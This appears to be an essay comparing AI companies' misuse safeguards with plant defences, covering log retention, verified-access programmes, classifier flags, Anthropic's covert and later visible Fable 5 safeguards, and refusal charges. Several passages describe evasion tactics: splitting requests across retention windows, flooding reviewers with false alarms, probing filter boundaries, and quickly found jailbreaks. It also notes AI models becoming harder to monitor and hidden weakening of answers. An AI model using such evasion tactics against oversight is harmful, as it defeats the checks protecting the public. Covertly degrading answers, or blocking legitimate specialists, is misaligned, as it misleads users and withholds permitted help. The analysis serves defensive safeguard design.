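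Offline review needs a record of what users did. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so a company that checks each exchange and then deletes it can miss the pattern. Records also help reveal stolen accounts, because a thief may use an account differently from its owner. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results.

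Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models mainly affected businesses that had arranged for the company to store nothing, since it already kept consumers' conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular. The length matters because an attacker who splits a project into ten requests and sends one a week will never have more than five in any 30-day window. Classifier results could help to detect such a project if a company keeps them for longer than the conversations. Anthropic retains classifier results even for customers whose conversations it does not store.

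Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag, but only up to a point. Suppose 100 of ten million accounts belong to attackers and 10,000 belong to specialists, such as virologists, whose work the classifier cannot distinguish from an attack. In each session, the classifier flags attackers and specialists half the time and everyone else 0.5% of the time. The table shows how many accounts of each kind would be flagged in every session if the flags were independent.

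| Sessions so far, all flagged | Attackers | Specialists | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 49,950 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 1 |

Without the specialists, accounts flagged three times in a row would include about ten attackers for every innocent user, which is enough to justify a ban. When the specialists are counted, there are 100 innocent accounts for every attacker in that group, and more flags will not improve the ratio.

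### Lower defences for verified users

Verified-access programmes use a different kind of evidence, proof that a person or organisation is in good standing. The company relaxes some safeguards for those who provide it. Plants have no close counterpart, because any caterpillar that eats their leaves damages them.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting its focus from what models can do to who is using them. In April 2026 the company planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the models respond at each level to requests about a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

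| Access | Request to write a working exploit for the flaw | Request to run the exploit on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | Refuses and offers safer help, or flags the chat | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Writes the exploit and a test server | Refuses and offers a safe way to check |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Writes a program to do so and tries it on a local test server |

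OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and does not intend it to be much more capable. The company offers it only with stronger verification and account controls. Even with Trusted Access, the safeguards block activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI's exploit-writing tests of GPT-6 Astra with and without Daybreak Blue showed that verification can make a large difference to what defenders get done. Those tests measure the benefit to approved users, but to judge the risk, outsiders would also need to know how often attackers gain approval.

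Anthropic has two similar programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic said in September that the programme would soon include Mythos-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for research. Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

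Access to Mythos began on a smaller scale than OpenAI's programme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that about 200 organisations would have access to the then-current Mythos model. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it.

Verification changes the odds for everyone, including people who don't apply. In the earlier example, suppose that a check approves 80% of the specialists and 2% of the attackers. The approved group then contains 8,000 specialists and 2 attackers, or one attacker for every 4,000 specialists. The remaining group contains 2,000 specialists and 98 attackers, or about one attacker for every 20 specialists, compared with one for every 100 before the check. An unapproved specialist now looks about five times as suspicious, even if they lack approval only because they work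 alone and have no institution to vouch for them.

A verified account is also worth stealing, because the thief gets the trust given to its owner. OpenAI therefore requires individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models to protect their accounts against phishing. Organisations can meet this requirement through their own login systems.

### Warnings between companies and governments

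An attacker banned by one AI company can try another, so companies could all benefit from sharing warnings, much as goldenrods do in a dense stand. But a company that reports a weakness in its own model may help its rivals or embarrass itself, and a leaked description of a jailbreak could help attackers.

When the US government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify it of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show officials its threat reports before publication, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. The company also opened a programme for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks could help companies understand each other's warnings. Anthropic gave no figures for how much misuse earlier sharing had prevented.

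The suspension of Fable 5 is the best-documented result of a shared warning. Amazon's warning about a bypass reached people who could act, and it led to a classifier that blocks the technique. It also led to Fable 5 being offline for about 19 days, although, on the public evidence, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

Priming suggests a more measured way to respond to an uncertain warning. A government that hears of a bypass could prepare testers and a temporary block within hours, but wait for test results before shutting down a model. This would be too slow if attackers were already using the bypass to cause irreversible harm, so some warnings would still justify an immediate shutdown.

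### Privacy, appeals and new accounts

A false alarm does more harm when a company remembers it. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request, the user loses one answer. But if the company also flags the account and applies stricter rules that block another 5% of its requests, a user who sends 200 requests a month loses ten more answers every month until the flag is removed. Letting flags expire, as a plant's short-term priming does, would limit this harm, but an attacker could then wait for them to expire.

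Keeping records also intrudes on privacy. Banks, law firms and hospitals may have promised their clients that no outside company will store their data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and designed a system to keep activity records in storage the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns of misuse and alert the customer's own staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Anthropic notes that human reviewers are still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, and Help Net Security observes that the customer now has to provide them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any storage, which makes Anthropic less able to detect slow attacks through their accounts.

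OpenAI announced a similar system in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with the 30-day rule Anthropic then had for businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks look across related exchanges and report only the type and severity of a problem to the company. OpenAI's staff can't see the conversations, even after one is flagged. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant material.

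This protects privacy but can make appeals harder. A law firm may be able to show that a flagged conversation was harmless only by revealing a client's secrets. If it can't reveal them, OpenAI has to decide the appeal without the best evidence.

OpenAI can also use memory as a triggered defence. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can withdraw a customer's no-storage option for particular models, then keep and review conversations its classifiers flag. Most customers are unaffected, but storage starts only after suspicion arises, so earlier conversations may be gone. OpenAI must also notify the customer in writing beforehand, which could warn an attacker inside that organisation.

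New accounts are a more basic problem for this kind of memory. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. A ban's effect depends on how quickly the attacker can replace the account. If Anthropic detects each account after three days and the attacker needs an hour to open another, bans keep the attacker out only about 1% of the time. If careful identity checks stretch the replacement time to 30 days, that figure rises to about 91%, but the checks also delay every honest new user.

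Anthropic tightened a rule for new accounts when it released Fable 5.1. Developers who open an account after the release can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking, because people had used this method to extract that thinking. Anthropic says it exempted existing accounts to limit disruption and will apply the rule to everyone with future models.

A plant stores the memory of an attack as a change in its own tissues, not as a record of the individual caterpillar, so the next insect meets a stronger defence whether or not it has fed there before. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to retrain a classifier after an attack. The new defence then applies to the attacker on any account, but also to every other user.

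## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Human attackers study a defence and change their methods, sometimes within hours. Insects and microbes adapt over many generations, through natural selection. A defence that works well today may therefore work less well once attackers have adapted. Most of the calculations so far leave this out and assume that attacks come at a fixed rate and do a fixed amount of damage, whatever the defender does.

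### Changing without getting stronger

*Defended Fortresses or Moving Targets?* (Adler and Karban, 1994) compares three strategies for a plant. A plant with a fixed defence keeps the same chemistry all its life. A plant with an optimal triggered defence strengthens it when herbivores attack and relaxes it when they stop. A "moving target" changes its chemistry at random after an attack, so it may end up no better defended than before. The change need not be truly random, as long as herbivores cannot predict it.

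In the simulation, plants using the three strategies compete for space while two kinds of herbivore, here called caterpillars and beetles, feed on them. A plant can have chemistry A or B. Caterpillars eat twice as much from A as from B, and beetles do the reverse. Outbreaks of each herbivore start at random and last 20 time steps on average, with about 33 steps between them.

| Conditions | Which strategy wins |
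|---|---|
| Constant attack | Fixed and triggered defence both survive; the moving target dies out |
| Outbreaks of caterpillars only; B slows growth by 10% | Triggered defence |
| Outbreaks of both; A and B grow equally fast | Moving target |
| Outbreaks of both; B slows growth by 10% | Fixed, with chemistry A |
| Outbreaks of both; B slows growth by 2.5% | Triggered defence if beetle outbreaks are small, moving target if they are large |

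The triggered defence does badly against two herbivores because Adler and Karban designed it for one, the caterpillar, and it treats all damage as caterpillar damage. Suppose beetles attack a plant with chemistry A and cause a loss of 0.5 units per step. If caterpillars had caused this loss, the outbreak would be half the usual size, and switching to chemistry B would cut the loss to 0.25. The plant switches, and the beetles now cause a loss of 1 unit per step. Caterpillars would cause that much loss on B only in an outbreak twice the usual size, which would do even more damage on A, so the plant stays with B.

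A moving target doesn't need to identify the herbivore. The faster it loses tissue, the sooner it changes, so it spends less time with the chemistry that the current herbivore eats faster. In a caterpillar outbreak, plants leave chemistry A twice as fast as chemistry B, and about two-thirds of them end up with B. Their average loss is about 0.67 units, compared with 0.75 for a plant that never changes and meets caterpillars and beetles equally often, and 0.5 for a plant that always has the right chemistry. A moving target therefore does reasonably well against an unknown attacker, although it is never the best response to a known one.

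Adler and Karban also doubted that ecologists can rank plants on a single scale from cheap and vulnerable to costly and well defended. They gave two reasons:

- Evidence that triggered defences are costly was weak in 1994. Wild tobacco with its defences switched on produced 38% fewer fruits, but tomato and wild cotton showed no measurable loss. Later work, including Baldwin's field experiments, has made this reason less persuasive.
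- The same response can help against one herbivore and hurt against another. Damaged squash leaves became more resistant to one species of beetle and more vulnerable to another. Damage to birch leaves slowed the growth of four species of caterpillar and two of sawfly, while two other sawflies grew as fast as before or faster.

The second reason still holds. If a response has opposite effects on two beetles, we can only say how well the plant is defended against a particular beetle.

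The herbivores in the main simulation do not learn, since their outbreaks follow a fixed random process. Adler and Karban got similar results when they let herbivores spend more time on plants they could eat easily, but even those herbivores did not evolve. The simulation therefore shows that a moving target helps against unpredictable attackers. The paper suggests that it also helps against attackers who exploit a predictable response. This is a reasonable extension, but the paper does not model it.

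### Setting off the wrong alarm

The Colorado potato beetle benefits from a predictable response in plants. Tomato plants respond to chewing insects through the jasmonate pathway, which leads to proteins that hinder the insects' digestion and growth. They respond to microbes through another pathway, controlled by salicylic acid, and activating one pathway can weaken the other.

Penn State's *Microbes help beetles defeat plant defenses* explains that the beetles have no salivary glands, so they regurgitate onto a leaf to start digesting it. The plant responds to gut bacteria in the fluid, and this interferes with its response to chewing, so the beetles develop more normally. *Herbivore exploits orally secreted bacteria to suppress plant defenses* (Chung, Rosa and colleagues, 2013) reports the tomato experiments that identified the role of the bacteria.

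The plant correctly detects the bacteria on its leaf, but its response to them weakens its response to a greater threat. A more sensitive detector for bacteria would not help and could make matters worse.

The beetle also feeds on several wild and cultivated relatives of the tomato. Chung, Scully and colleagues (2017) point out in *Host plant species determines symbiotic bacterial community mediating suppression of plant defenses* that an insect's food plant helps determine which bacteria live in its gut. The beetle's ability to suppress a plant's defences may therefore depend on what it has eaten.

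Some bacteria use the same conflict in the opposite direction. Many plants keep their leaf pores closed when they detect microbes, which helps to shut the microbes out. The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* makes coronatine, which resembles jasmonic acid and suppresses the signals that keep the pores closed. *Optimizing defence, counter-defence and counter-counter defence in parasitic and trophic interactions* (Schuster, Ewald and colleagues, 2019) describes how plants counter this by suppressing their own jasmonate pathway so that the pores stay shut.

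### Guards and decoys

A plant can also make its alarm system harder to evade by monitoring what an attacker needs to change. Many microbes inject a plant cell with proteins called effectors, which alter some of the cell's proteins to make infection easier. Other plant proteins, called guards, monitor these targets. If an effector alters a target, the guard sets off an immune response that usually kills the cell and stops the infection from spreading. A microbe that changes its outward appearance will still set off the guard if it attacks the same target.

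The target usually has other functions in the cell, which limits how far it can evolve into a better alarm. Some plants seem to have got around this limit with decoys, proteins that resemble the target but have no other function. Researchers have proposed examples in tomato, pepper and thale cress. *On the evolution of decoys in plant immune systems* (Ispolatov and Doebeli, 2010) models two ways in which a decoy could help. As a trigger, it attracts an effector and alerts the guard. As a sink, it binds the effector and keeps it away from the real target without alerting the guard, which protects the cell from both infection and its own immune response.

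The model adds up the losses from making decoys, from cells that the immune response kills, and from undetected infections. Each undetected infection exposes five more cells to attack. If more than one exposure in five led to another undetected infection, the microbe would spread until the plant died.

Sinks work best when each decoy takes few resources to make, because the plant has to make a lot of them. When each decoy takes more resources, the plant does better with a few that act as triggers. Triggers also work better when the attack is more severe, for example when the microbe injects more effectors. These results come from a simple model with invented values, so they show that both kinds could evolve but not how common either is.

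Protecting a defence in this way uses resources that could have gone into more of the defence itself. Schuster and colleagues studied this choice for an organism that makes a toxin and has an enemy whose enzyme destroys it. The organism can make more toxin or an inhibitor that blocks the enzyme, and they calculated when the inhibitor is worthwhile. Some plants make both a toxin and an inhibitor. The South American shrub *Psychotria viridis* makes the toxin dimethyltryptamine and compounds that block the enzyme animals use to break it down.

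Let *C* be the organism's total budget, *T* the part it spends on toxin, and *K* a constant that is smaller when the inhibitor binds more tightly. In the simplest version of the model, the toxin's total effect over time is proportional to

*T*(*K* + *C* − *T*).

In this version, the inhibitor is worth making only if *K* is less than *C*. If *C* is 10 and *K* is 0.5, the organism does best by putting 5.25 into toxin and the rest into inhibitor, which has about 5.5 times the effect of putting everything into toxin. If *K* is 20 instead, the inhibitor is so weak that the organism does best by making only toxin, and an even split would reduce the effect by more than a third.

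### What attackers can learn about a filter

AI companies face attackers who learn much faster than beetles evolve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign, which the company attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax, to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models by collecting their answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was changing its target rather than getting around a safeguard, but this shows how quickly an organised attacker can react.

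Attackers can study a permanent filter for as long as it stays unchanged. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This is a big improvement, but several hours is still short compared with the months a filter may be in use.

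Suppose an attacker needs ten hours to find a gap in the filter. If the filter stays the same for a year, the attacker can use that gap for almost the whole year. If the company replaces the filter every week with one that is equally strong but has different gaps, the attacker has to spend ten hours every week, or 520 hours a year, to keep getting through. Regular replacement therefore makes attacks much more laborious without making any version of the filter stronger.

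Replacing filters would bring less benefit in practice, because filters trained on similar data probably share many gaps, and a replacement may reopen an old one. Every replacement also needs testing, and its new false alarms would make it harder for users to predict which requests will work. Retraining a classifier after a bypass is different because it aims to close a known gap.

An attacker can defeat a triggered defence by keeping the cue below the threshold or by setting off the defence needlessly. Needless alarms do harm even if each one is easy to dismiss. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 1,000 flagged accounts a day and ordinary traffic produces 900. If someone adds another 9,100, the reviewers can check only a tenth of the total and will probably miss a real attack. The company may then raise its threshold to reduce the workload, which makes it easier for an attacker to stay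 below it.

Plant guards suggest a partial remedy, which is to monitor something the attacker can't avoid changing. A person can word a request in countless ways, but a harmful answer has to contain harmful information and a harmful action has to affect some system. This is a reason to check answers and actions as well as requests. Computer security also uses decoys, such as fake passwords stored where no legitimate user would need them. Any attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder, so it makes a good trigger.

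A cue can also weaken without an outside attacker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found this when it tested how well monitors can follow frontier models through their written reasoning.

### Detectors that make different mistakes

A second detector helps most if it catches the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss a share *m* of attacks, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

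*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, 2.8% get past both, and with a correlation of 0.8, 8.2% do. At 0.8, the second detector adds little protection, but the company still has to run it and deal with its false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly Anthropic's detectors ranked attempted jailbreaks, from least to most suspicious. The small classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with that of an even smaller classifier. Combining the probe with the small classifier also let through the fewest attacks. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly, though it used about a third more computing.

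The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The classifiers process the text of an exchange, while the probe processes the protected model's internal activations. Wording that gets a request past a separate classifier may not hide it from the probe, because the model has to understand the request to answer it.

Two features of the test may make the combination look better than it is. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair of detectors on the same data they used to measure its performance. The attacks were also a fixed collection, written by people who were not trying to defeat this particular pair. Someone who knows about both detectors will look for requests that both miss, so the detectors' mistakes will probably overlap more on new attacks than on old ones. Paid testers later attacked the finished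 cascade, which is a better test of this, and found only one serious weakness.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

An attacker learns less from a safeguard that gives no sign that it has fired. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it used safeguards of this kind for requests about developing frontier language models, including designing the infrastructure or chips to train them. The system card disclosed that the safeguards existed, but Anthropic did not tell users when one affected their answer.

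According to the system card, quoted in Interconnects, the safeguards made Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Fable 5 did not fall back to another model. Anthropic said the reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

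Researchers and developers objected within hours, some of them to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concerns that hidden changes would interfere with benchmarking and make it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases.

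Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says that withholding capabilities from AI research caused outrage in its own right, though it notes that the system card describes a narrower target than all AI research.

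Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation to developers: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. The company said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives, but it now considered this the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

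The technical part of this argument seems sound. Suppose requests lie on a scale of 1,000 steps from harmless to forbidden, and a filter visibly blocks everything beyond a certain step. An attacker who can test any step can find the boundary in about ten attempts, because each answer halves the remaining range. The company therefore has to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. If the filter instead weakens answers without notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the filter was triggered, which is slower and less certain.

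But secrecy is least effective against the companies this safeguard was aimed at. They develop frontier models and measure the quality of AI systems as part of their work, and the system card had described what to look for. An ordinary programmer is much less likely to notice a weakened answer.

Secrecy also makes each false alarm more harmful. Suppose a narrow hidden filter weakens the answers to 100 harmless requests, and each weakened answer wastes eight hours of the user's work. A broader visible filter sends 1,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, and each switch delays the user by one minute. The hidden filter wastes 800 hours and the visible one about 17, even though the visible one makes ten times as many mistakes. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, and Anthropic relies partly on such reports to improve its classifiers.

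Hidden safeguards also disadvantage people whose requests never trigger them, as a permanent defence would. Once users know that the model may weaken an answer without notice, they have reason to wonder whether any poor answer was weakened deliberately. The safeguard fires on 0.03% of traffic, but the loss of trust can affect the rest.

The hidden safeguard resembles a plant decoy that acts as a sink, because it absorbs an attack without raising an alarm. The plant's decoy has no other job in the cell, so binding it does little harm. But Anthropic's hidden safeguard could also catch innocent users, who had no way of knowing about it.

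Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the safeguard visible but thought the company should drop its restrictions on AI research entirely. Anthropic kept them, and by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. If that is accurate, making the safeguard visible did not cause a lasting problem with false alarms, at least compared with Anthropic's other classifiers.

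### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic also tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its visible safeguards by charging for some refused requests. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers paid nothing for a request that Fable 5 refused before producing any output. The request did not count towards their usage limits either, so an attacker could test the classifiers for free.

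By September, Anthropic charged for such refusals if they came from its classifiers for biology, frontier model development, or distillation (copying a model through its answers). Early refusals in other categories, including cybersecurity, remained free. Anthropic charged only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which makes sense because fewer innocent people pay that way.

The charge falls most heavily on people who make many attempts. If each refused request costs one cent, someone who sends 100,000 of them pays $1,000, while a user wrongly refused five times pays five cents. This could discourage an attacker who wants to copy a model cheaply, since copying takes many requests. It is unlikely to stop a well-funded group that wants help with a biological weapon, because such a group could easily afford $1,000.

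Some legitimate specialists also face these charges. A toxicologist whose question is refused and passed to a weaker model pays for both the refused request and the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of reprocessing the conversation. Anthropic doesn't count a block on legitimate dual-use research as a false positive, so a low false-positive rate doesn't mean that such researchers rarely face these charges.
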